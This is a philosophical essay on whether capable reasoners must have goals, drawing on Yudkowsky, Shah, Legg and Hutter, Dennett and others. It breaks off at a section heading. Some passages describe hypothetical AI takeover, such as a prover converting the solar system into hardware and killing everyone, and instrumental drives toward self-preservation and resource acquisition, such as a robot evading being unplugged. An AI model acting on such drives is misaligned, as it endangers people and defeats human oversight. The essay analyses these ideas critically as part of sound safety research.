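# Does intelligence require goals?

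## The claim that a capable reasoner must be an agent

The question of whether intelligence requires goals belongs to the philosophy of artificial intelligence, but it also draws on decision theory, logic and the study of the brain. Some writers hold that any system able to reason well has to choose what to think about, and that anything that chooses has aims and acts on them. Others hold that a system could know, infer and predict at any level of skill without pursuing anything. It matters which side is right, and whether both mean the same thing by "goal", because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns machines whose aims conflict with human ones.

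An automated theorem prover is a good test case because few people would think it has ambitions. Given some axioms and a statement, it searches for a chain of inferences from the axioms to the statement. Suppose a mathematician uses it to look for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The program tries one lemma (an intermediate result on the way to a proof), gets nowhere, drops it and tries another, which works. Anyone reading the log would describe the run in roughly those words, which raises the question of whether the program wants to prove the theorem.

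The biologist Daniel McShea would reject this claim. In *Machine wanting*, McShea (2013) argues that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not propositions. He concludes that no chain of pure logic can end in one, so no pure-logic machine will ever have a motive. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow draws a similar conclusion about computers in general. In *Computers Don't Want*, Fortnow (2025) writes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, only follows simple instructions, and that our inability to foresee where they lead is no evidence of desire.

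Neither argument quite settles the matter. A proof on paper cannot want anything, but a running prover is also a physical process, and McShea's premise leaves open what kind of process that is. Readers replied to Fortnow under the post that brains presumably compute too. If following low-level rules ruled out wanting, it might well mean that people don't want anything either.

### The argument in steps

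A reasoner, as the term is used here, is any system that derives conclusions from information, whether or not it acts on them. An agent is a system that selects its outputs for what they bring about. ("Agent" has other uses. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) separates "agentic" systems, such as assistants that run on language models, from fully autonomous "agential" ones, which so far are all living things, and from plain tools.) The claim is that every capable reasoner is an agent in this report's sense. The reasons for it are scattered across decades of papers, mailing lists and blog posts, so the order below is this report's reconstruction.

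1. A capable reasoner cannot draw every inference open to it, so it must select.
2. Selecting well means preferring some computations to others for what they lead to.
3. An observer can represent whatever selects in this way as having goals.
4. The reasoner's selections and outputs are actions.
5. So the reasoner is an agent.

It is hard to dispute that a reasoner must choose which inferences to draw. From a single fact P, a prover can infer "P or Q" for any Q, then "P and P", and so on without end, so a program that drew inferences in no particular order would spend nearly all its time on useless ones. In *The athymhormic AI* (2005), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written on this question since the 1990s, responded to a suggestion that the first useful general AI might be a pure "epistemic engine", with knowledge and no drives. "You have to decide what to think," he wrote. He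 said that a reasoner must also decide where to use its computing power and how valuable a piece of information is, and that he did not know how to build an efficient estimator of real-world probabilities without a system of preferences to guide those decisions.

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2008) gave a longer version in *Dreams of Friendliness*, arguing that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, needs goals. People suppose otherwise, he wrote, because answering a question doesn't feel like pursuing anything. But when someone asks the time and you say "7:30", your answer depends on a brain that evolution shaped for such feats, a watch you bought on purpose, and an unnoticed wish to reply. An oracle likewise has to plan how it gathers knowledge and pick one answer from a vast space of possible responses. Only a tiny fraction of those responses are good, so some process must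 be selecting for them. Yudkowsky concluded that the goal of answering questions leads to the subgoals of choosing efficient methods, getting information, and improving the oracle's own code.

The watch, though, is an awkward example for this conclusion, because it is also a very improbable arrangement of matter that hits a narrow target, and it has no goals. The watchmaker did the aiming earlier. A good reasoner needs a great deal of optimisation somewhere in its history, but this does not show that the reasoner itself does the optimising when it runs. A prover might pick its lemmas by a fixed rule that an engineer tuned over many years, and the preference for one computation over another "for what it leads to" would then have been the engineer's.

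The idea of representing a system as having goals comes from decision theory. A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation it can meet. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, or to whole histories, with higher numbers for the preferred ones. The expected utility of an option is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. If finishing a proof adds 10 and attempting any lemma subtracts 1, then a lemma with a 40 per cent chance of leading to the proof has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, and a lemma with a 20 per cent chance has 1. A prover whose policy is to try the more promising lemma behaves as though it maximised expected utility, whether or not it stores any such numbers.

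In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) points out that any policy perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. This is true even of a robot that only twitches, so calling a system a utility maximiser implies little about it.

If we keep to the definition of an agent, I think most of the argument's problems come from calling selections and outputs "actions," even though this looks like a mere choice of terms.

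An agent selects its outputs for their effects, but the argument is only about a reasoner's need to select among inferences inside the machine. A theorem prover could choose its lemmas carefully and then print whatever proof it found, without regard to the effects of printing it. The argument therefore supports at most the weaker conclusion that a capable reasoner is an agent with respect to its own computations.

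### The further step into the world

Many who accept the argument add that such a reasoner will pursue outcomes in the world outside itself. In a common example, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so, killing everyone. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already treated this scenario as a familiar example used by sceptics.

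The argument for this claim relies on instrumental subgoals, which a system seeks because they help it reach a further goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few subgoals help with almost any final goal, including staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. Eric Drexler, an engineer and writer on future technology, accepts this. But he writes in *The Resource Frame* (2025) that the argument covers only systems that act on final goals, and that many discussions omit this condition and apply the argument to anything intelligent enough. As Shah notes, Omohundro's paper included the condition by defining an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

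The prover would therefore need a goal beyond the proof search to go from working on lemmas to acting on the solar system, and none of the five steps includes one. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the magazine The Argument makes a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The magazine says the book barely argues for some of its premises, including that nobody can soon build a smarter-than-human AI without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. This is a little harsh, because Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for that premise, but their argument rests on how training works, not on what reasoning is.

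### Three senses of "goal"

The word "goal" changes meaning over the course of the argument. In its weakest sense, it means an attributed goal, an aim that an observer can use to describe or predict a system, whatever is inside it. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2001 text, an adding machine adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65. An observer will suppose that its goal is to produce 67 and predict that it will add 3 to 64. The prediction would be just as accurate if the machine merely looked up each number in a table.

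A represented goal is something stored inside a system that specifies what the system is to achieve. The theorem prover is a clear example, since it holds the formula still to be proved in memory and uses it to guide the search. *Thoughts on Goals* (2010), a blog post on inference systems, treats a query as a goal in this sense. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Pei Wang similarly distinguishes a goal as a regularity in where a system is heading from a goal as a statement that the system attempts to realise. The two can look alike from outside, so *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store goal information.

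A system with a world-directed goal selects outputs to bring about an outcome outside itself, and changes its means when circumstances change. An example from Blackson's course notes, *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence*, shows how much this differs from a represented goal. Aesop's fox believes that the crow has the cheese, that the crow sings if the fox praises it, that the fox will be near the cheese once the crow sings, and that to have a thing one must be near it and pick it up. If a logic program is given the sentence "I have the cheese" as a question, it works backwards through these beliefs (backward chaining) and arrives at two conditions, "I praise the crow" and "I pick up the cheese". Neither is among the fox's beliefs, so the program answers no and stops. If the fox is instead given the sentence as something to achieve, the two conditions become things to do. Blackson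 says that backward chaining alone is not enough to model a rational agent.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, regrets that we use one word for both the drives of evolved creatures, which have a deep impulse to stay alive, and the narrow targets that people program into machines. That contrast is partly about where goals come from, and it does not match the other distinctions. A programmed target can also be world-directed if the system keeps finding new ways to reach it.

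### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Goals entered AI in the 1950s with its first problem solvers, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver. In late February 1999, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, debated whether a machine needs goals at all. Yudkowsky (1999) argued in *Re: Posthuman mind control* that goals are "entirely unnecessary" and that superintelligent machines would probably have no goal systems. He thought any system that can reason abstractly, reflect on its own reasoning and learn rules of thumb would still be able to make choices, and that those choices would follow from what it knows.

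About three hours later, Yudkowsky (1999) went further in *Comparative AI disasters*, calling a goal system a messy and rigid way of "caching" decisions. Caching a result means storing it so that it doesn't have to be worked out again. A driver who has decided to reach the motorway doesn't have to reconsider the whole journey at every junction. On this view, the goal only saves this work, by linking a class of facts to a class of choices.

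Two replies came quickly. Billy Brown (1999), in *RE: Comparative AI disasters*, observed that a reasoning engine whose goal system starts empty still has an implicit goal, "figure out what to do next", which leads it to fill that system. Bostrom (1999), in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, argued that anything that behaves intelligently has purposes by definition, because intelligent behaviour is smart, purposeful action. He could imagine a cold, shrewd military commander with no emotions, but the commander must still know what outcome he is after. A few weeks later, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky proposed spreading goals through the knowledge base instead of keeping them in a few tokens, and having the AI assume only that each choice has one "most correct" option. Brown could fairly have answered that looking for the most correct option is a goal.

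By 2001 Yudkowsky had reversed himself: "Any real-world AI will employ goal-oriented cognition." The alternative he considered was a machine that takes the first option in alphabetical order, whose actions would cancel one another out. This is a weak alternative, because a fixed rule can also produce steady behaviour, as a thermostat shows. He kept the caching idea, but only to explain subgoals. In his example, event A is worth 14.81 more to the system than its absence, and event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A. E then has a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29, and loses it as soon as A stops mattering or E stops leading to A. Yudkowsky wrote that a mind with enough computing power could drop subgoals altogether and judge every action directly by its effect on the final goal, which he now considered necessary.

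The question came up again in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed building AI as a tool rather than an agent. Yudkowsky (2012) replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the two would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior.

### Four readings of "requires"

Bostrom was discussing what "intelligent" means, while Yudkowsky in 1999 was discussing what an engineer would have to put in the code, so they were hardly contradicting each other. "Intelligence requires goals" can be read in at least four ways, and different things would show each reading to be false.

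The claim that a capable reasoner must be an agent may be true by definition. Cardoso (2022) reports in *Tracing Back the Roots of the Concept of Teleology* that in many parts of AI the basic notion is the "rational agent", and intelligence means finding ways to achieve goals. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, likewise requires a model good enough for choosing actions by their results, not just for prediction. If the claim is true by definition, no machine could refute it, but we also can't use it to predict what a machine will do. A prover that only infers proves the same theorems whether or not we call it intelligent. Shah is willing to give up the word, and would then ask whether people might build something else that is as useful and less dangerous.

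Goals may instead be necessary because of how reasoning works, as Yudkowsky argued in 2005 and 2008. A reasoner that chose its inferences well without internally weighing them by their results would be a counterexample. If the claim is true, the goals that reasoning requires are goals about computation.

Soares (2023), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that success at long tasks and wanting "in the behaviorist sense" are two descriptions of the same behaviour. For example, a chess program that wins however its opponent moves can also be described as reliably steering the board towards checkmate, as though checkmate were its goal. Soares calls the point "almost tautological", and it is for tasks that consist of steering something past obstacles. Shah's twitching robot doesn't want anything in this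 sense, because it doesn't steer anything. But how far the steering extends depends on the task. The chess program steers a chessboard, and the obstacles a theorem prover faces all lie in the proof.

The last reading of the claim is about what training produces. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make high-reward behaviour more likely. In training by prediction, it is adjusted to get better at guessing the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building AIs that can do impressive enough things "will tend to cause the AIs to want things". By wanting, they mean reliably steering the world, with or without feelings.

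Yudkowsky and Soares argue that flexible steering works better than following a fixed recipe. *The Road to Wanting*, a companion page, starts with a thermostat, which will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks at 67°F. It then describes a digger wasp studied by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, then goes in to inspect the burrow. Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away forty times, and each time she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. In another colony, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Beavers probably do better still, and switch to different twigs when the first ones break. At each stage, the animal that models the world and plans copes with more obstacles than the one that follows a recipe, just as a driver with a map copes better than one who has memorised the turns. Yudkowsky and Soares expect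 training to favour modelling and planning for the same reason evolution did.

Drexler doubts the parallel between evolution and training. Evolution selected whole organisms for staying alive, while training adjusts parameters to improve performance on tasks, and learning to win a game does not make a system want to play it. Drexler accepts that machines can pick up goal-directed habits from reinforcement learning or from imitating the people in their training data, and denies only that capability makes this inevitable. On this view, one highly capable design that stays within bounds is enough to refute the claim that dangerous agency always emerges. It would not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they wrote "will tend to", which allows for exceptions.

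## Intelligence: definitions with goals and without them

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it may seem that anything intelligent must have goals. The best-known definition of this kind comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" excludes strength, tools and luck. Two chess players who see the same winning move are equally intelligent in this respect, even if one is too ill to lift the piece.

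In a 1983 memo called *Defining intelligence*, McCarthy described the exercise as "not very fruitful" but still listed two abilities of an intelligent entity. The first is being good at understanding the situation in which it has to act. Successful action may demonstrate this understanding but "isn't identical with it". The second is being good at deciding what to do, and only this ability assumes that the entity has goals.

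Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reads McCarthy more strictly. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and that large language models have none. Patel suggested that they have the goal of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton answered that this is not a goal because predicting tokens doesn't change the world or influence the tokens that arrive.

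Sutton's earlier commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), sets a much looser test, under which a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". Whether a system has a goal therefore depends partly on the observer. Someone living in a house understands the thermostat by the temperature it keeps, while someone repairing it thinks about the parts. A language model that only predicts text would easily pass this test, because assuming that it will favour whatever a person would probably write next predicts its output quite well, and nobody can foresee its next word by following billions of multiplications. To exclude the model, Sutton needs the extra condition from the interview, that the outcome must be a change in the world. But he also told Patel that in mathematics these systems "can have a goal to find the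 proof", and finding a proof doesn't change the world in his sense either.

McCarthy also doesn't specify whose goals he means. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* pointed out that they need not be the system's own, since "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". The example is imperfect because a servant presumably has some private goals too, but an ability to achieve goals can be an ability to achieve someone else's.

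### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea into mathematics. Their informal definition is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By "agent" they mean anything that takes in observations and rewards and sends back actions, whether or not it selects the actions for their effects. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

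- π is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
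- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's average performance with simple environments counting most.

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it earns rewards in one fairly complex environment and almost nowhere else.

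None of these symbols stands for a goal. Legg and Hutter say the goal is implicit in the environment, which supplies the rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins money for a correct guess. Their example of an agent that performs well is one that always guesses one. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and no strategy does better. But the agent would still guess one if wrong guesses started to pay, and it is hard to see what it wants.

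Legg and Hutter grant that an agent with no objective could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This seems hasty, because a machine that correctly answers hard physics questions has shown a useful ability whether or not it has goals.

The person measuring also has to choose the weights, and different weights could reverse the ranking of the same two agents. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Shown 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits equally well and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting environments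 this way.

### Skill and prediction

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles for testing AI, objects to using skill as the measure of intelligence, since developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience.

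In Chollet's set-up, the system sees training examples and produces a "skill program", and a scoring function then marks the program's answers in new situations. If two systems start with the same knowledge and see the same ten examples, the one whose program scores higher is more intelligent. The scoring function is part of the task, and how much each task counts is a value judgement that Chollet calls subjective. Chollet mentions a goal of the system only once, in quotation marks. He assumes that the goal is to generate good programs and adds, "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal" ("IS" is the intelligent system). The measure depends only on the programs, their scores and the experience behind them, so removing this assumption would not change any system's score.

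An even more minimal definition would equate intelligence with prediction. Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal form of prediction in the 1960s, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, trace the universal measure back to that work. Solomonoff induction assigns a starting weight of 2^(−K) to every hypothesis that a computer could run, where K is again the length of the hypothesis's shortest program. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data so far. The forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

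With just two hypotheses, the sum can be done by hand. Suppose the first hypothesis is that rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, and the second is that a fair coin toss decides each day's weather. If the first takes 3 bits to write down and the second takes 1 bit (both lengths are invented), their starting weights are 1/8 and 1/2. The next four days are rainy, dry, rainy and dry. This sequence has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis, so its weight stays at 1/8, and a probability of 1/16 under the second, so its weight falls to 1/32. The first hypothesis now has four fifths of the total weight, so the chance of rain on the fifth day is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

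Such a forecast is usually scored by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This forecaster's loss would be 0.15 bits if it rained on the fifth day and 3.32 bits if it stayed dry. The losses over a sequence add up to roughly the number of bits needed to store the sequence using a code based on the forecasts, which is why people treat good prediction and good compression as the same skill.

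Solomonoff's method also guarantees a limit on total loss. The true hypothesis, μ, is one of the terms in the weighted sum, so the sum assigns any sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ assigns it. Taking logarithms shows that the method's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew μ from the start by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence. Forecasts are not chosen for their effects at any point in the calculation. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, because no program can compute K in every case, but real predictors can approximate it.

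Chollet doubts that compression is enough, because the shortest program that would have handled the past perfectly may leave out information needed in the future. Still, compression can solve some of Chollet's own ARC puzzles. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that CompressARC, which compresses one puzzle at a time, scored about 20 to 34 per cent on the first ARC set, compared with about 45 and 52 per cent for two other prize-winning entries of 2025.

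### The evaluator's goal and the system's goal

Suppose a weather predictor gives an 80 per cent chance of rain for Monday and 30 per cent for Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. Its total log loss is about 0.84 bits, compared with 2 bits for a forecaster who always said 50 per cent. If a hotel owner instead scores the same forecasts by how many guests they attract, the predictor does poorly, because saying 5 per cent every day would attract many more. The new scoring changes nothing inside the predictor, which will go on issuing the same kind of forecast, whereas a forecaster that aimed to attract guests would have changed its numbers.

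A chess analyser is a slightly harder case because it does represent a goal: its search treats checkmate as the thing to reach. It rates every legal move in a position, and an examiner counts how often the top-rated move is the best. But the analyser looks for White's best move, then Black's best reply, then White's best answer to that, so it represents the aims of both players and can hardly be trying to win for both. The wish to win or lose belongs to the person using the ratings. A parent who wants to lose to a child, for example, can choose the lowest-rated moves.

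In both examples, the evaluator's goal determines what counts as a good score, but the system can score well without having that goal.

The obvious reply is that both systems are narrow. "Always guess one" fails if the coins are bent. A player who does well with any pair of coins has to notice which guesses are rewarded and switch to them. A system that does well on thousands of measures can't have a separate rule built in for each, so it must find out what each one rewards and work towards that. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting and nothing for climbing, but a much larger reward for sliding back down, so a good agent has to give up reward now for more later. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest version of Chollet's benchmark, takes this further. It puts the test-taker into interactive games without instructions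 or a stated objective, and "goal-setting" is one of the four abilities it tests.

The reply is right about tests made up of actions. A system that plays an unfamiliar game well chooses moves for their consequences, so it is an agent at least while the game lasts. But a system can be able to serve any goal without having one, just as an empty taxi can reach any address in the city without having a destination. A broad test also doesn't have to consist of actions. Someone could ask a single predictor about storms, elections and chess endings, or ask which fertiliser would raise a field's yield the most. To answer the last question, the predictor has to predict the yield under each fertiliser and name the one with the highest. The farmer supplies the goal as part of the question, and the predictor need not keep it afterwards.

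Legg and Hutter's theoretical best agent, called AIXI, shows how the two abilities fit together. AIXI weighs every possible environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, much as Solomonoff induction does. It works out what reward each course of action would bring, then takes the action with the highest expected total. Without the last step, AIXI would still have all its knowledge, including what would follow from every possible action. Its Υ would fall steeply, because Υ counts rewards from actions, but its log loss would be unchanged. This doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point that a reasoner with limited time must choose what to compute, since AIXI has unlimited computing power and doesn't have to choose. Adding the last step back might take very little work, which is a reason to worry about powerful predictors even if they have no goals.

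### The case against prediction alone

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that prediction alone is not intelligence under any standard definition. Their main claim is that an intelligent system doesn't need a body but does need grounding, meaning that its symbols must get their meaning from something outside the symbols. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that a system with all four would satisfy each of five published definitions, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. They then assert that prediction alone satisfies none of the five, and conclude that intelligence requires grounding because the other three properties require it.

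The conclusion about what intelligence requires doesn't follow from the argument about the four properties. Ma and Narayanan argue that the four are sufficient for intelligence, but the conclusion follows only if they are necessary. Similarly, owning a bicycle and a car is sufficient for getting to work, but it doesn't follow that getting to work requires a car.

The argument therefore depends on its remaining assertion, the one about prediction. This is plainly true of some of the five definitions. The psychologist David Wechsler's, from 1958, includes the capacity "to act purposefully", so a system that only predicts fails it by definition. The assertion is much less clearly true of Chollet's definition. Ma and Narayanan say that learning from experience in Chollet's sense needs "a stateful understanding of utility", which they count as motivation, but Chollet takes the scores from the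 task and declines to model any motive. None of the five defines intelligence as prediction or compression, so the survey was very unlikely to favour a system that only predicts.

Ma and Narayanan also require less of a system than the word "motivation" suggests. They allow that "an uncaring computer algorithm that only does as instructed" could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively, and in their main example a human sets the goals. So on their account, an intelligent system need not have any goals before someone gives it a task.

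Their more interesting premise is that a system learns what causes what by acting and seeing what changes, and that a program without such feedback can't generalise beyond its training. Acting is a good way to learn about causes, but people also learn from experiments that others have run, and a predictor trained on the records of clinical trials could do the same. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is evidence against the premise, though the paper lists it among systems that learn by trial and error. It learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, and it predicts the shapes of proteins that weren't in its training data.

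### What a definition can settle

A definition can settle what a score measures and which systems a word applies to. Sutton denies that language models are intelligent. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in a *Nature* commentary that by reasonable standards today's systems are already generally intelligent, as reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Part of that disagreement is about the word, and *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* recommends dropping the word in such cases and naming the ability each side has in mind. Part of the disagreement would remain, because Sutton also says that language models can't predict what will happen in the world and don't adjust when something unexpected happens. Experiments can test both claims.

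A definition can also hide a question that needs testing. A commenter on *Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range* complained that Legg's definition makes more intelligence always better for reaching goals. Whether smarter agents reach more of their goals is an empirical question, though most people would guess that they usually do. Whether intelligent systems have goals is also an empirical question, unless the definition already includes goals.

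## Goals: having one and being describable as having one

The argument that a capable reasoner must be an agent includes the claim that an observer can represent such a reasoner as having goals. This is true, but an observer can represent even a lectern in a similar way. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore tried to work out when describing a system as having goals is informative about the system, and when it reflects only the observer's ingenuity.

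Most of these attempts start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

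A person playing against a chess computer can't work through its circuits, but can reason that it won't take the knight because it knows it would then lose a rook. Usually many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so the intentional stance narrows the possibilities even when it can't single out one move. Dennett also applies it to a thermostat, described as turning off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, and even to clams and lightning.

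Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that the intentional stance can be applied even to a lectern. Suppose the lectern in his lecture room believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts that it will stay put, and it does. He answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With a chess computer, by contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what it will do.

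That answer seems to make having goals depend on who is watching. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people particle by particle. Dennett replies that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers. If they see only those movements, they miss that countless others would have had the same effect on the market.

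By this standard, a theorem prover has the goal of proving its theorem if assuming that it has this goal is a good way to predict its behavior. Often it would be, since the prover drops lemmas that lead nowhere and stops when it has a proof. But the goal may have very little specific content. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if someone attached it to a different sensor and switch, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. Likewise, a prover's symbols for numbers could equally stand for anything else that satisfies the same axioms.

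### A utility function for any behaviour

Utility functions look like a more exact way to attribute goals, but as Shah pointed out, some utility function fits any policy at all. To write it out for a given policy, let a history be the full sequence of what a system observes and does. Then

U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the policy takes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy is certain to score 1, whatever its surroundings do. No history scores more than 1, so the policy maximises expected utility.

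Suppose that each second, Shah's twitching robot can either twitch or roll forward, which gives eight possible sequences of actions over three seconds. If twitching all three times scores 1 and the other seven sequences score 0, the robot gets the highest possible score by only twitching. Rolling forward even once, to escape a fire, would give it a score of 0. Katja Grace (2021) discusses a similar creature that only twitches and notes that others made the point before Shah.

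It matters that the score covers the whole history. Suppose the utility were instead the number of twitches, and someone was about to unplug the robot. A robot that stayed and twitched would not be maximising, because it could roll away from the socket first and then twitch for years. We can therefore use the goal "as many twitches as possible" to predict something new, but we can't do this with the all-or-nothing score, because we need to know the robot's whole policy before we can write the score down. Coherence theorems, which derive a utility function from consistent preferences, have the same problem unless something limits what the utilities can depend on.

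*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the construction to every object in the universe by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the object's behaviour actually causes and 0 to anything else it might have caused. The comment accepts Shah's conclusion, but argues that if modelling something as a maximiser is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller. This returns to Dennett's standard, but doesn't settle what makes such a model a good idea.

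In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, describes a robot whose behaviour fits a goal at first but later stops fitting it. The robot moves forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. Anyone watching would say it wants to rid the world of blue. But when a grey projector casts a blue hologram into the room, the robot fires at the hologram every time and ignores the projector. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens on its camera, it shoots yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. Alexander then adds a human-level intelligence in a side module and teaches it how holograms work, but the robot goes on firing because its program never consults the module.

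An observer could patch the goal to "minimise whatever looks blue through the current lens, except for holograms", but Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. With enough patches, the goal becomes the all-or-nothing utility function. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and says the goal belonged to the people who built it.

A reader's comment under the post complicates the case with a second robot, which models the world as a grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and counts blue cells as bad. It would fire in exactly the same situations as the first, so nobody could tell the two apart just by watching them. Yet the second robot has a represented goal and chooses its shots for the effects it predicts.

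### Whether the goal is the better description

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's standard into a calculation. A "device" description gives a system's output directly for each input. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer starts out thinking the two kinds of description equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule:

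P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Here G is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, weighted by how plausible each description was beforehand. D is the same average for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depended on what was in front of it and the direction of its last move. With 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, there were over 200 trillion possible rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions gave its path about 940 times the probability that the device descriptions did, so P(agent) was about 99.9 per cent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36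 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. One that ran in circles for 25 steps counted as a device, at odds of hundreds of millions to one.

This rules out the twitching robot, because its all-or-nothing utility function has to contain its whole policy, so the goal can't be a shorter description than the mechanism. For a thermostat the two descriptions are about equally simple, and Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case. Their clearest example of an agent is, surprisingly, a network inside AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

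One theorem prover always tries the shortest lemma first. This rule predicts its choices perfectly, so the prover is a device. Another uses a trained network to pick the lemma most likely to lead to a proof, and should count as an agent for the same reason as AlphaGo's network. But this classification depends on how long the observer watches. Suppose the trained prover chooses between two lemmas at a time and picks the useful one nine times in ten, and that the network takes ten million bits to write down. Predicting its choices from the goal alone gives a log loss of about 0.47 bits per choice. After some 21 million choices, the total loss exceeds the length of the network, and the exact mechanical description is shorter overall. An observer who watched for longer than that would call the trained prover a device too, although nothing in it had changed.

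### Whether behaviour changes when its effects change

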